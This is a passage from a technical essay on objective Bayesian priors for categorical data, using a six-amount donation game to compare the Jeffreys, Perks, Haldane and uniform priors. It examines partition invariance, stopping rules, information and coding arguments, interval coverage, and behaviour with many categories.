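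Suppose an analyst divides the six donations into a low group (0, 2 and 4) and a high group (6, 8 and 10), and $\theta_L$ is the probability that a player gives a low amount. Merging categories in a Dirichlet distribution adds their pseudo-counts, so the six-category Jeffreys prior implies that $\theta_L$ has a beta distribution with both parameters 3/2. If the analyst had recorded only "low" or "high", Jeffreys's rule would have given a beta distribution with both parameters 1/2. The first density peaks at one half, where the second has its minimum, and the probability that $\theta_L$ is below 0.1 is about 0.05 under the first prior and 0.205 under the second.

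The difference persists after the player sees some data. In the earlier example, four of the five observed players gave a low amount. The probability that the next one also gives a low amount is $(4 + 1.5)/(5 + 3) = 0.69$ with six categories and $(4 + 0.5)/(5 + 1) = 0.75$ with two.

This does not contradict the invariance proof, which covers only one-to-one changes of parameter. Going from six probabilities to the share of one group is not one-to-one, because we cannot recover the six from the share. Kass and Wasserman nevertheless regard the two problems as closely related. They use Glenn Shafer's example of life around the star Sirius. Indifference gives life a probability of 1/2 if the possibilities are "life" and "no life", but 1/3 if they are "life", "planets without life" and "no planets". Kass and Wasserman describe this as the finite version of the problem with changing parameters.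 Jeffreys's rule solves only the continuous version.

The four standard priors behave differently when we merge the donations. The table gives the two beta parameters for the first group's share.

| Prior | Two categories from the start | Six merged three and three | Six merged one and five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane (limit) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Perks | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/6, 5/6 |
| Jeffreys | 1/2, 1/2 | 3/2, 3/2 | 1/2, 5/2 |
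| Uniform | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |

Perks's prior stays consistent when categories are merged into groups of equal size, because its total strength is always one. It becomes inconsistent when the groups are unequal, as when six possible donations are reduced to nothing or something. The prior probability that the next player gives nothing is 1/6 if we start from the six donations and 1/2 if we start from the two categories. Every proper prior that treats the categories alike has this problem. Merging two of three such categories gives the merged category twice the pseudo-count of the other, but starting with two categories would give them equal pseudo-counts. The two results agree only if the pseudo-count is zero, as in Haldane's improper prior.

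Diniz, De Bock and Van Camp, in *Characterizing Dirichlet priors*, make this kind of consistency an axiom. They ask the analyst to specify a prediction method for every way of dividing up the possible outcomes. The method is partition invariant if, whatever the data, it gives an event the same probability under every division that can describe it. In their simplest example, using a uniform prior on every division violates this condition. Categories $A$ and $B$ start out equally probable, but splitting $B$ into two parts makes it twice as probable as $A$.

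Partition invariance provably requires Dirichlet priors whose pseudo-counts add when categories merge, provided that there are more than two possible outcomes and the predictions meet four other conditions. Predictions must obey the laws of probability, ignore the order of the observations, give every finite sequence of outcomes a positive probability, and be able to change in response to data. The theorem therefore supports the Dirichlet family but not the rule of giving every category one half however the outcomes are divided. It also excludes Haldane's prior, which gives zero probability to all other categories after observations of only one kind. An analyst who wants to keep one half has to choose one division as basic and derive the others from it by addition, so a group of three donations would have parameter 3/2.

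Full partition invariance is less clearly desirable. In the main example of *Characterizing Dirichlet priors*, two physicians have different Dirichlet priors about the outcomes of a treatment for men and women. Eight patients, six of them men, then receive the treatment, and four are cured. The first physician gives the next patient a 7/10 probability of a cure and the second gives 3/10, whether or not the records include sex. An equal mixture of their priors gives 23/36 with the sexes recorded and 1/2 without. Diniz and colleagues find this example particularly convincing as an argument for invariance. But the first physician expected mostly men and the second mostly women, so the recorded sexes are evidence that the first was better informed. It seems reasonable for the mixed prediction to move toward the first physician's.

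The weaker requirement that predictions agree before any data arrive is hard to give up. Yet even this fails if the analyst applies Jeffreys's rule separately to each division into categories. The probability that two players chosen at random are both in the low group is $(1.5 \times 2.5)/(3 \times 4) = 0.31$ under the six-category prior and $(0.5 \times 1.5)/(1 \times 2) = 0.375$ under the two-category prior.

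Diniz and colleagues add that their principle does not suit categories that are ordered or related. Donations are ordered, so a player who sees several people give 8 might reasonably expect more gifts of 10 than of 0. But under a Dirichlet prior, observing an 8 lowers the probabilities of 0 and 10 by the same proportion.

Kass and Wasserman do not think the problem is very serious in practice, because scientific judgement usually suggests a meaningful level of detail. The rules of the donation game fix six amounts, but a player who wants to know only whether others contribute anything has an equally good reason to use two categories. With few observations, the choice of categories affects the answer.

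Bernardo prefers to choose the prior according to the quantity of interest. When that quantity is the probability of one category, his reference prior gives the same posterior as Jeffreys's rule would if all the other categories were merged, however many there are. For the ratio of two categories' probabilities, his method uses a different prior. This removes the dependence on irrelevant categories, but the analyst no longer has a single distribution to use for every question about the set of categories.

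### Dependence on the sampling plan

The Fisher information is an average over everything that could have been observed, so it depends on the design of the study, including when the observer intended to stop. In the derivation of one half, the number of observations dropped out as a constant because it was fixed in advance, but it would remain if it depended on $\theta$.

Sun and Berger (2008), in *Objective Bayesian analysis under sequential experimentation*, use a lemma that the information in such a study equals the expected number of observations times the information in one. Suppose a player watches others until $r$ of them have given nothing, and let $\theta$ be the probability of giving nothing. The expected number of observations is $r/\theta$, so Jeffreys's rule gives

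$$p(\theta) \propto \sqrt{\frac{r}{\theta}\cdot\frac{1}{\theta(1-\theta)}} \propto \theta^{-1}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}$$

This prior is improper because its integral near zero is infinite. It gives more weight to small values of $\theta$ than the arcsine law does, because the player watches for longer and learns more when free riders are rare.

*The Bayesian Way* (2025) discusses the standard example of 3 successes in 12 trials, where a success is a player who gives nothing. The observer may have planned to watch 12 players, or to stop at the third success, which came with the twelfth player. As Bernard noted, the likelihood is the same either way. But under Jeffreys's rule, the probability that the next player gives nothing is $3.5/13 = 0.269$ with the first plan and $3/12.5 = 0.240$ with the second. With 30 successes in 120 trials, the figures would be 0.252 and 0.249.

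The discrepancy can be much larger with more categories. With $k$ categories there are $k-1$ free parameters, and Sun and Berger's formula multiplies the usual prior by the expected sample size raised to the power $(k-1)/2$. For the six donations, stopping at the $r$-th gift of nothing multiplies the prior by $\theta_0^{-5/2}$, where $\theta_0$ is the probability of that gift. The pseudo-count for giving nothing falls from 1/2 to $-2$. If sampling stops at the third such gift, after 12 observations, the probability that the next player gives nothing is $(3 - 2)/(12 + 0.5) = 0.08$, although a quarter of the observed players did. With a fixed sample of 12, it would be $3.5/15 = 0.23$. If sampling stops at the first or second gift of nothing, the posterior is improper. Sun and Berger warn that the Jeffreys prior can be "seriously deficient" with several parameters. They prefer reference priors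 that deal with one parameter at a time and, under conditions they specify, depend on the expected sample size only through its square root.

Kass and Wasserman point out that the order of two studies can also matter. Suppose a player first watches eight others, two of whom give nothing, and then keeps watching until one more gives nothing, which takes four further players. If the player derives a prior from the first study and updates it on both, the prediction is 0.269. If the studies had been done in reverse order, with the same results, it would be 0.240. The player could avoid this dependence on order by deriving one prior from the combined plan, whose expected length is $8 + 1/\theta$, but that is a third prior, and the player would have to know about the second study before beginning the first.

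These results violate the likelihood principle, which requires two experiments to support the same conclusions about a parameter if their likelihoods are proportional. For many Bayesians, the principle is a main attraction of their approach. A conventional significance test of $\theta = 1/2$ gives a p-value of 0.073 for 3 successes in 12 trials under the first plan and 0.033 under the second, and Bayesians have long considered this dependence on the observer's intentions absurd. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) quotes the statistician L. J. Savage, who thought the idea that stopping rules are irrelevant a scandal when he first heard it in 1952, but later could scarcely believe that anyone resisted it. The lectures add that Bayesians get the same answer under both plans unless their prior depends on the stopping rule, as the Jeffreys prior does.

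One possible defence is that the choice of plan gives information about $\theta$. Kass and Wasserman mention this argument without relying on it. In the donation game, someone who decides to wait for three free riders presumably thinks that they are not very rare, which would justify shifting weight away from small values of $\theta$, but the prior for that plan shifts weight towards them.

Bernardo replies that an objective prior is meant to show what one could conclude if one's prior knowledge were such that the data dominated it, not to describe anyone's opinion. How far the data can dominate depends on the experiment, so a different experiment may need a different prior. He also argues that nobody can carefully specify a personal prior for a complex model with many parameters, and that a convenient choice may hide assumptions that determine the result.

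Letting the prior depend on the stopping rule is a coherent position for someone reporting the results of a study. But the prior can then no longer be read as what a person believes before the data arrive, since a player's opinion of the other players should not depend on how long the player intends to watch them. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) draws the same conclusion, treating this dependence as a sign that statisticians choose the Jeffreys prior for its useful properties rather than because it expresses a real belief.

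### Jaynes's argument for Haldane's prior

The physicist E. T. Jaynes also based a prior on invariance, but arrived at a different one. *Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968) starts from the requirement that two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. The laws of probability already determine how any given prior changes when we change parameters, so Jaynes argued that the task is to find which parameter the analyst should give a flat prior. He looked for changes that turn the problem into an equivalent one. If a person's ignorance is the same before and after such a change, the prior must be the same function.

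For an event with two outcomes, Jaynes imagined a large population whose members hold different opinions about the probability $\theta$ of success. Everyone then receives the same piece of evidence. By Bayes's theorem, each person's odds are multiplied by the same number $a$, the ratio between the probabilities of the evidence given success and given failure:

$$\theta' = \frac{a\theta}{1-\theta+a\theta}$$

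Jaynes called a population completely ignorant if multiplying everyone's odds by any positive constant $a$ leaves the distribution of opinions unchanged. This multiplication adds $\log a$ to the log-odds. Only a density that is flat in the log-odds is unchanged by every such shift, and that density is Haldane's prior. *A Noninformative Prior on a Space of Distribution Functions* (Terenin and Draper, 2017) extends the argument to any number of categories. It multiplies each probability by its own positive constant and rescales the results to sum to one. The only prior unchanged by all such transformations is the Dirichlet limit with every parameter zero.

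Jeffreys's invariance means that two analysts who describe the same problem on different scales will agree. Jaynes treated the prior as the distribution of opinions in a population and required it to stay the same when the probabilities themselves change. The arcsine law fails this requirement. Multiplying everyone's odds by 9 moves a probability of 0.5 to 0.9. Only people who started below 0.5 are then below 0.9, so the share of the population below 0.9 falls from 0.80 to 0.50.

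Jaynes's requirement depends on accepting his definition of ignorance. His use of a population is also awkward, because its members disagree about the probability of a single event, while the statistician wants a prior for an unknown long-run frequency. Jaynes's argument does not show that the distribution of the members' probabilities must be the same as that prior.

Jaynes supported his result with the example of an unlabelled chemical. If one small sample dissolves in water, a chemist will conclude at once that the rest would dissolve too. The uniform prior gives a probability of only 2/3 that the next sample dissolves, and the Jeffreys prior gives 3/4. Under Haldane's prior, the posterior puts overwhelming weight on $\theta = 1$. Jaynes considered this the right answer here, although Jeffreys had rejected the prior for the same behaviour.

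But Jaynes limited his conclusion to people who do not know whether both outcomes are possible. He observed that Haldane's prior becomes the uniform distribution after one success and one failure, and he recommended the uniform prior for anyone who knows that either can occur. Players who have read the rules of the donation game know that others can give something or nothing. By Jaynes's reasoning, they should start from a pseudo-count of one.

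## Arguments for one half from information, coding and error rates

An analyst who is not persuaded by the invariance argument might still choose the Jeffreys prior for the results it gives. Bernardo (2009), in *Comment*, calls Jeffreys's rule "the objective prior of choice" for regular problems with one continuous parameter. He lists several justifications, including one based on how much an analyst can expect to learn from the data and another based on how often interval estimates contain the true value. Information theorists have added a closely related argument about data compression. All of these arguments work best with two categories and many observations.

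### Learning as much as possible from the data

Before seeing any data, an analyst can calculate how much they should expect to learn. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, averaged over all the data that might occur, which is also the mutual information between the parameter and the data. If the prior puts all its weight on one value, there is nothing left to learn and the measure is zero. In 1979 Bernardo proposed the reference prior, which maximizes this measure in the limit of endlessly repeated observations.

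For a single regular parameter, the reference prior is the Jeffreys prior. With many observations, the posterior is close to a normal distribution with variance $1/(n\,I(\theta))$. The expected information is the entropy of the prior (a measure of its spread) minus the average entropy of the posterior, which for this normal distribution is $\tfrac12\log[2\pi e/(n\,I(\theta))]$. Hence

$$\text{expected information} \approx \frac12\log\frac{n}{2\pi e} + \int p(\theta)\,\log\frac{\sqrt{I(\theta)}}{p(\theta)}\,d\theta$$

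If $C$ is the integral of $\sqrt{I(\theta)}$, the Jeffreys density is $\sqrt{I(\theta)}/C$, and the last term equals $\log C$ minus the divergence of $p$ from the Jeffreys prior. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the term is largest when $p$ is the Jeffreys prior.

For two categories, $C = \pi$, and the expected information under the uniform prior is below the maximum by $\log\pi - 1 = 0.145$, or about 0.21 bits. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) With 100 observations, the expected information is roughly 2.9 bits under the Jeffreys prior and 2.7 under the uniform prior. The gap stays about the same as the sample grows, so this is a fairly weak reason to prefer one half to one.

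With several parameters, the same calculation leads to the determinant version of Jeffreys's rule. But Berger, Bernardo and Sun, in *Objective Bayesian Inference and its Relationship to Frequentism*, reject that result and write that they know of no problem with several parameters in which anyone has verified the rule to be satisfactory. They object that, for categorical data, the half-counts can outweigh the observations when there are many categories. Jeffreys himself dropped the rule for a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, because it did not subtract the usual degree of freedom for estimating the mean.

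Their alternative is to maximise the information about one quantity at a time. Suppose a player in the donation game wants to know $\theta_0$, the probability that someone gives nothing. In its simplest version, the method goes as follows:

1. Hold $\theta_0$ fixed, and apply Jeffreys's rule to how the remaining probability divides among the other five donations. This gives a Dirichlet prior with parameters one half for their relative shares.
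2. Average the model over those shares, which leaves $\theta_0$ as the only parameter.
3. Find the reference prior for $\theta_0$ in this simpler model, which is the arcsine law.

The combined prior is the six-category Jeffreys prior multiplied by $(1-\theta_0)^{-2}$. For a player interested in gifts of 4 units, the factor is $(1-\theta_4)^{-2}$ instead. Each of the six amounts therefore has its own prior, and the resulting probabilities do not add up to 1. In the earlier example, where three of five players gave 4 units, one gave 6 and one gave nothing, the reference prior for each amount gives a probability of $3.5/6 = 0.58$ for a 4, $0.25$ each for 0 and 6, and $0.08$ each for 2, 8 and 10. The total is 1.33.

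This works for a statistician who reports one proportion at a time, but not for a player who has to weigh all six possibilities at once. For the player's problem, Berger and colleagues suggest a compromise, a single Dirichlet prior with a pseudo-count of about $1/k$ per category. Reference analysis therefore supports one half when there are two categories, or when one category is set against all the rest, but its main proponents recommend something close to Perks's prior when all the categories are considered together.

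### Predicting and compressing a sequence

If a forecaster gives a sequence of observations the probability $q$, a computer can store that sequence in about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, so better forecasts mean shorter files. A forecaster who starts from the Jeffreys prior uses the general formula for the predictive probability, with every pseudo-count set to one half:

$$P(\text{next is } i) = \frac{n_i+\tfrac12}{n+\tfrac k2}$$

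Information theorists call this the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule, after a 1981 paper. *Sequential Universal Modeling for Non-Binary Sequences with Constrained Distributions* (2020) adapts it to sources whose probabilities are known to lie within certain limits.

Suppose five players give 4, 4, 0, 6 and 4 units, in that order. The rule gives these donations probabilities of 1/6, 3/8, 1/10, 1/12 and 5/14. Their product is 1/5376, or 12.4 bits. A forecaster who knew the final proportions in advance (3/5, 1/5 and 1/5) would have given the sequence a probability of 27/3125, or 6.9 bits. The difference of 5.5 bits, called the regret, measures the loss from not knowing $\theta$.

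The table shows the regret in bits for this sequence and two others.

| Pseudo-count | 4, 4, 0, 6, 4 | Five equal donations | Five different donations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 (Perks) | 6.5 | 4.4 | 8.2 |
| 1/3 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| 1/2 (Jeffreys) | 5.5 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| 1 (uniform) | 5.4 | 8.0 | 3.3 |
| Lowest possible worst case | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

For each of the four pseudo-counts, the largest regret in its row is also the largest over all sequences of five donations. The last row shows normalised maximum likelihood, the benchmark used by Watanabe, Roos and Myllymäki in *Achievability of Asymptotic Minimax Regret in Online and Batch Prediction*. This method gives each sequence a probability proportional to the highest probability that any $\theta$ could give it, so its regret is the same for every sequence. Any forecaster who does better than this method on one sequence must do worse on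 another.

Jeffreys's one half has a lower worst case here than Perks's prior or the uniform prior, but one third is better still. This agrees with *Minimax Optimal Bayes Mixtures for Memoryless Sources*, a thesis that finds one third is the best Dirichlet parameter when there are many categories relative to observations.

In long sequences, the advantage moves to one half. The lowest possible worst-case regret approaches

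$$\frac{k-1}{2}\log\frac{n}{2\pi} + \log\frac{\pi^{k/2}}{\Gamma(k/2)}$$

The leading term, $\frac{k-1}{2}\log n$, arises because the data determine each of the $k-1$ free probabilities to within an error proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, and writing a number down to that precision takes about $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits. The constant on the right is the logarithm of the area of the piece of sphere on which the Jeffreys prior is uniform. For 100 donations in six categories, the formula gives about 14 extra bits. If the donations fall in the same proportions as in the example, a forecaster who knew the proportions would need 137 bits, so not knowing them adds about a tenth to the length.

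Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron studied the expected regret, in which the sequence is random and the comparison is with a forecaster who knows the true $\theta$. When there is one parameter, this cost is approximately

$$\frac12\log\frac{n}{2\pi e} + \log\frac{\sqrt{I(\theta)}}{p(\theta)}$$

The Jeffreys prior makes the second term the same for every $\theta$. Any other prior reduces the excess code length for some values and increases it for others. With two categories and a long sequence, the uniform prior uses about 0.65 fewer bits than the Jeffreys prior if $\theta$ is 0.5, but about 1.7 more if $\theta$ is 0.01. Averaging the expected excess over the prior gives the expected information from the previous section. The prior that minimises the worst expected excess also maximises the expected information, so the coding argument leads to the reference prior.

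Takeuchi and Barron (2024), in *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures*, point out that Clarke and Barron's result covers only regions that stay away from the boundary of the parameter space. For categorical data, the boundary is where at least one category has probability zero. The normal approximation fails near the boundary, and the Jeffreys prior's regret is higher than it should be. The excess can be calculated using a lemma by Watanabe and colleagues. In a long sequence, each category that never occurs adds half a bit to the regret. If every player gives the same amount, the Jeffreys forecaster's regret is 2.5 bits above the lowest possible worst case, and this excess does not shrink as the sequence gets longer.

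Qun Xie and Barron repaired the problem by moving some of the prior towards the boundary. With two categories, their prior puts a total weight of $n^{-1/8}$ on the two points $1/n$ and $1 - 1/n$, and spreads the rest according to the arcsine law. The worst-case regret then approaches the minimum over the whole simplex. However, the added weight is still 0.56 at 100 observations and 0.18 at a million. Watanabe and colleagues found a simpler repair, which keeps the Dirichlet form but lowers the pseudo-count to

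$$\frac12 - \frac{\ln 2}{2\ln n}$$

This is 0.42 for 100 observations and 0.47 for a million. Either way, the forecaster has to know the length of the sequence in advance. Watanabe and colleagues conjecture that no rule can reach the minimum in the limit without knowing the length, and they prove it for a slightly stricter criterion.

*The Optimality of Jeffreys Prior for Online Density Estimation* (2012) proves that a Bayesian forecaster can be exactly optimal only by using the Jeffreys prior. When such a forecaster is optimal, the optimal forecasts do not depend on the length of the sequence. For categorical data they do, so no Bayesian forecaster is exactly optimal. Suppose we record only whether each player gives anything, and the first player gives nothing. The optimal probability that the second player also gives nothing is 0.800 if the second player is the last and 0.795 if there will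 be a third. It approaches the Krichevsky–Trofimov value of 0.75 as the planned length increases.

It makes sense to worry about the worst case when designing software that must compress any file, but the worst case matters less to someone who has a rough idea of what people will do. The uniform prior gave a slightly shorter code than the Jeffreys prior on the mixed sequence in the table, and a player who expects varied donations has little reason to guard against five identical ones.

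### How often the intervals are right

A frequentist wants a 95% interval to contain the true $\theta$ in 95% of repeated samples, whatever $\theta$ is. Bayesian intervals do not automatically do this, but in 1963 B. L. Welch and H. W. Peers showed that for a single regular parameter the Jeffreys prior comes closer than any other prior. If an analyst uses this prior to compute a limit that $\theta$ falls below with posterior probability 95%, the coverage error is of order $1/n$. With any other smooth prior it is generally of order $1/\sqrt n$.

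On the angle scale, where $\theta = \sin^2 a$, the estimate of $a$ from many observations is roughly normal, with the same spread wherever the true value lies. A flat prior then gives a posterior of the same shape as the sampling distribution, so the Bayesian limits have the right coverage. Only the Jeffreys prior is flat in $a$. A prior that slopes on this scale shifts the posterior by a distance of order $1/n$. Since the posterior's width is of order $1/\sqrt n$, the shift is a fraction of order $1/\sqrt n$ of the width. In a two-sided interval, the coverage errors at the two ends largely cancel, so the choice of prior matters less.

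Berger and colleagues explain that with several parameters, the matching prior can differ from one quantity to another, and Jeffreys's rule may not give a matching prior at all. The six-category Jeffreys prior gives the proportion for any single donation a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and 5/2, but the matching prior for a single proportion is the arcsine law, whose parameters are both 1/2. Coverage, like information, therefore favours setting both parameters to one half when one category is compared with all the others combined.

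Counts are also whole numbers, which the theory for smooth models does not account for. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, therefore calculated coverage exactly. For a given $n$ and $\theta$, they added up the binomial probabilities of the counts whose intervals contain $\theta$, and repeated this over a fine grid of values. They compared the coverage and expected length of about ten types of interval, mostly at the 95% level.

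They mainly criticized the standard textbook interval, which is the observed proportion plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors. Its coverage is erratic. With 100 observations, it is 0.952 if $\theta$ is 0.106 and 0.911 if $\theta$ is 0.107. At $\theta = 0.5$, it is 0.951 with 17 observations but only 0.919 with 40. At $\theta = 0.005$, it rises to 0.945 at 591 observations, then falls to 0.792 at 592.

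The Jeffreys interval runs from the 2.5% to the 97.5% point of a beta distribution with parameters $x + \tfrac12$ and $n - x + \tfrac12$, where $x$ is the number of successes in $n$ observations. Brown and colleagues set the lower limit to 0 when $x = 0$ and the upper limit to 1 when $x = n$. We can compare the exact coverage of the Jeffreys interval with that of the standard interval using the limits they publish for ten observations.

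| True $\theta$ | Standard interval | Jeffreys interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.650 | 0.987 |
| 0.2 | 0.886 | 0.967 |
| 0.3 | 0.840 | 0.924 |
| 0.4 | 0.899 | 0.941 |
| 0.5 | 0.891 | 0.979 |

The coverage of the Jeffreys interval still rises and falls as $\theta$ changes, which no non-random interval for counts can avoid. Brown and colleagues found that its average coverage is very close to 95% even in small samples. For samples of up to 40, they recommend either this interval or one that E. B. Wilson published in 1927. For larger samples, they recommend a method by Alan Agresti and Brent Coull that is easier to calculate and performs about as well.

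Coverage drops sharply when $\theta$ is near 0 or 1. With ten observations and $\theta$ just above 0.217, coverage is about 0.87, because the interval for zero successes ends at 0.217 and so misses $\theta$. Brown and colleagues remove the worst drops by widening the intervals for counts at or next to the extremes.

The half also has a frequentist explanation. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which guarantees at least 95% coverage, takes its lower limit from a beta distribution with parameters $x$ and $n-x+1$, and its upper limit from one with parameters $x+1$ and $n-x$. It is usually too wide. A common correction counts only half the probability of the observed result when computing each tail. This gives nearly the same limits as the Jeffreys interval, which takes both from a beta distribution with parameters $x+\tfrac12$ and $n-x+\tfrac12$. For 3 successes in 12 trials, the Clopper–Pearson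 interval runs from 0.055 to 0.572 and the Jeffreys interval from 0.076 to 0.529.

These results are much stronger evidence against the textbook interval than for one half over one. The comparison did not include an interval based on the uniform prior. For any proper prior, the coverage of a 95% posterior interval is exactly 95% when averaged over $\theta$ with the prior as weights. Brown and colleagues averaged over $\theta$ with equal weights, so an interval from the uniform prior would have an average coverage of exactly 95% by their measure. The good results also depend on cutting equal tails from the posterior. Coverage was worse when Brown and colleagues instead kept the values of highest density.

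### What changes when the data are limited

The information argument yields the Jeffreys prior only as the number of observations goes to infinity. For any fixed number of observations, the prior that maximises the expected information is almost always discrete, putting all its weight on a finite set of points. Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues (2017), in *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model*, argue that analysts should take this finite-data prior seriously.

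The simplest example is a coin tossed once. The prior that maximizes the expected information from the toss puts half its weight on $\theta = 0$ and half on $\theta = 1$. The toss then reveals $\theta$, so the analyst learns exactly one bit. The expected information is 0.44 bits under the Jeffreys prior and 0.28 bits under the uniform prior.

For two tosses, the prior that maximizes the expected information puts weights of 15/34 on each of 0 and 1 and 2/17 on one half. The expected information is then 1.09 bits, compared with 0.70 under the Jeffreys prior. As the number of tosses $n$ grows, more points appear between 0 and 1, and the prior approaches the arcsine law. *A scaling law from discrete to continuous solutions of channel capacity problems* (2017) studies how this happens. In the coin problem, the number of points grows roughly as $n^{2/3}$, faster than the number of distinguishable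 values of $\theta$, which grows as $\sqrt n$.

If a prior maximizes the expected information, the divergence between the data distribution at $\theta$ and the average data distribution equals that information wherever the prior has weight, and is no higher anywhere else. With finite data, this divergence is a smooth function of $\theta$. Unless it is constant, it can reach its maximum at only finitely many points, so the prior can have weight only at those points.

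Mattingly and colleagues focus mainly on scientific models with many parameters, some of which the data barely constrain. One of their examples is a radioactive source containing two isotopes with unknown decay rates, measured at two times. If the measurements are very noisy, the best prior allows only two extreme cases, in which both isotopes decay instantly or neither decays. With less noise, it adds cases in which the two rates are equal, and it includes general pairs of rates only when the data are precise. The Jeffreys prior is the same at every noise level.

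Abbott and Machta (2022) show in *Far from Asymptopia* that the Jeffreys prior can badly distort predictions when a model has many parameters. They fitted sums of exponential decays to the same 26 measurements, using models with between 1 and 26 unknown rates. With three rates, the Jeffreys prior gave a reasonable fit. With 26, it moved the average prediction more than 20 standard deviations away from the best fit, and the expected information fell below one bit.

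Such errors occur because Jeffreys's rule counts volume in every direction, including directions too narrow to measure with the data. Abbott and Machta illustrate this with a long cone. Position along its length is easy to measure, but its width is always less than one standard deviation. With 25 such narrow directions, the prior density for the position is proportional to the 25th power of the distance from the tip. On a cone of length 50, half the prior lies beyond 48.7, even though the extra width there cannot be detected from the data.

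The same problem appears in models of enzyme reactions. Abbott and Machta score a prior by how far the expected coding redundancy at the worst parameter value exceeds the average redundancy. For the Jeffreys prior, this excess is about 14 bits with three reaction rates and 28 bits with eight. The optimal discrete prior has no excess. In their decay models, the Jeffreys prior has some excess even with unlimited data because of what happens near the edges of the parameter space, the same kind of shortfall that Xie and Barron had to correct.

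The categorical model is much less lopsided. Measured by Fisher distance, it forms part of a sphere, so all the categories have equivalent positions. With six donations and five observations, the centre of the simplex, where all donations are equally likely, is about 1.9 standard deviations from the nearest point where one of them is impossible. An error of 20 standard deviations is impossible here. But with a thousand categories and 100 observations, the distance is only 0.6, and the data can hardly distinguish a category of average probability from one that never occurs.

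The discrete prior also has the obvious drawback of ruling out nearly every possible value of $\theta$. A player who plans to watch two others, and sees one give something and the other nothing, would conclude that $\theta$ is exactly one half. If both give nothing, the player would put the chance of a third free rider at 31/32, compared with 5/6 under the Jeffreys prior. Berger and colleagues find such priors unappealing in practice, partly because they change with the sample size.

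Mattingly and colleagues reply that excluding the true value is not a flaw. Scientists often use simplified theories that they know to be false in detail. Along any well-measured direction, the gaps between the points are also no worse than rounding to the precision of the data. This is a reasonable defence for someone who will analyse one fixed data set, but it does not help a player who might keep watching. Someone who planned for a single observation and saw a free rider would be certain that nobody ever gives anything, and could not update on the first donation. Mattingly and colleagues accept that a further experiment may require a new prior, and that Bayes's theorem does not describe the resulting change of opinion.

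## What the prior assumes when categories are many

The Jeffreys prior assigns a pseudo-count of one half to each of $k$ categories, so its strength is $k/2$. This is 3 for the six donations, but 500 for a thousand categories, such as the words in a small vocabulary. A prior this strong makes definite predictions. The combined probability of any 500 of the thousand categories has a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 250, so it lies between 0.456 and 0.544 with 95% prior probability. With only two categories, the probability of either one has about a one-in-five chance of being below 0.1 under the Jeffreys prior.

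### Three observations in a thousand categories

*Overall Objective Priors* gives the standard example of this problem. Of three observations spread over 1,000 possible categories, two fall into category 240 and one into category 876. The posterior mean is then 2.5/503 for category 240, 1.5/503 for category 876 and 0.5/503 for each of the others. The two observed categories together get 4/503 of the probability, or about 0.008, and the 998 empty categories get the remaining 0.992. The uniform prior does slightly worse, giving the two observed categories 5/1003 between them.

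Berger and colleagues know of no problem with several parameters for which they would recommend Jeffreys's rule, because its prior always seems either too diffuse or, as here, too concentrated. Berger (2025) repeated the example in a conference talk, *Counterexamples that helped to shape the objective Bayesian philosophy*, and called the rule great in one dimension and bad in higher ones. He found it particularly troubling that category 240 has a posterior probability of only 0.005 even though it has two of the three observations.

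His other example in that talk involves pairs of normal measurements, where each pair has its own mean and all the pairs share one variance. As the number of pairs grows, the posterior under Jeffreys's rule settles on half the true variance. The categorical problem is milder because, if the list of categories is fixed, enough data will outweigh even 500 pseudo-observations.

The paper's verdict on several parameters is also too sweeping by its own reasoning. Its first recommendation is to use a reference prior that is the same for every parameter, if one can be found. When a model consists of independent parts with one parameter each, this common prior exists and coincides with the Jeffreys prior. Suppose the total number of observations is random and the count in each category is an independent Poisson variable with its own rate $\psi_i$. The common prior is then proportional to $\prod_i\psi_i^{-1/2}$,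 and the rates, converted into shares of their total, have a Dirichlet posterior with parameters $n_i + \tfrac12$, as under Jeffreys's rule. Berger and colleagues could reply that the rates are not the quantities of interest here, and they do warn that a common reference prior can be poor for other functions of the parameters. Still, it is awkward for the answer to depend on whether the sample size was fixed in advance, when the likelihood for the shares is the same.

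The data chosen for the example also affect how bad the Jeffreys prior looks. The probability that at least two of the first three observations fall into the same category is 0.009 under the Jeffreys prior and 0.83 under Perks's prior, which has a pseudo-count of 1/1000. The observed pattern, with two observations in one category and the third in another, is about 56 times as probable under Perks's prior, so it is strong evidence for that prior over Jeffreys's. If the three observations had fallen into three different categories, the evidence would have favoured the Jeffreys prior by about 6 to 1. A prior that makes repeats very unlikely is sensible for draws from a drum of a thousand numbered balls, but a poor choice for words in a text, where a few are very common.

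### Priors with less total weight

For the probability of a single category, the reference prior leads to a beta posterior with parameters $n_i+\tfrac12$ and $n-n_i+\tfrac12$. In the example, its mean is 0.625 for category 240, 0.375 for category 876 and 0.125 for each empty category. Because each mean is computed separately, the thousand means need not sum to 1, and here they sum to 125.75. With six donations and five observations, the total was only 1.33.

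Berger and colleagues therefore looked for the symmetric Dirichlet prior that comes closest to all these separate answers at once:

1. With a pseudo-count of $a$ per category, the posterior for one category is a beta distribution with parameters $n_i+a$ and $n-n_i+(k-1)a$.
2. Calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this distribution and the reference posterior for the same category.
3. Average the divergence over the possible counts $n_i$, weighting each by its probability when $\theta_i$ follows the arcsine law.
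4. Choose the $a$ that makes the average smallest.

They did this numerically for 10, 100, 200 and 1,000 categories and for samples of 5 to 500. The best value was always close to $0.8/k$. With 100 observations, it was 0.083 for ten categories and 0.00076 for a thousand. For practical purposes they round it to $1/k$, which is Perks's prior. With this prior, category 240 has a posterior mean of about 0.5, category 876 about 0.25, and each empty category about 1/4000.

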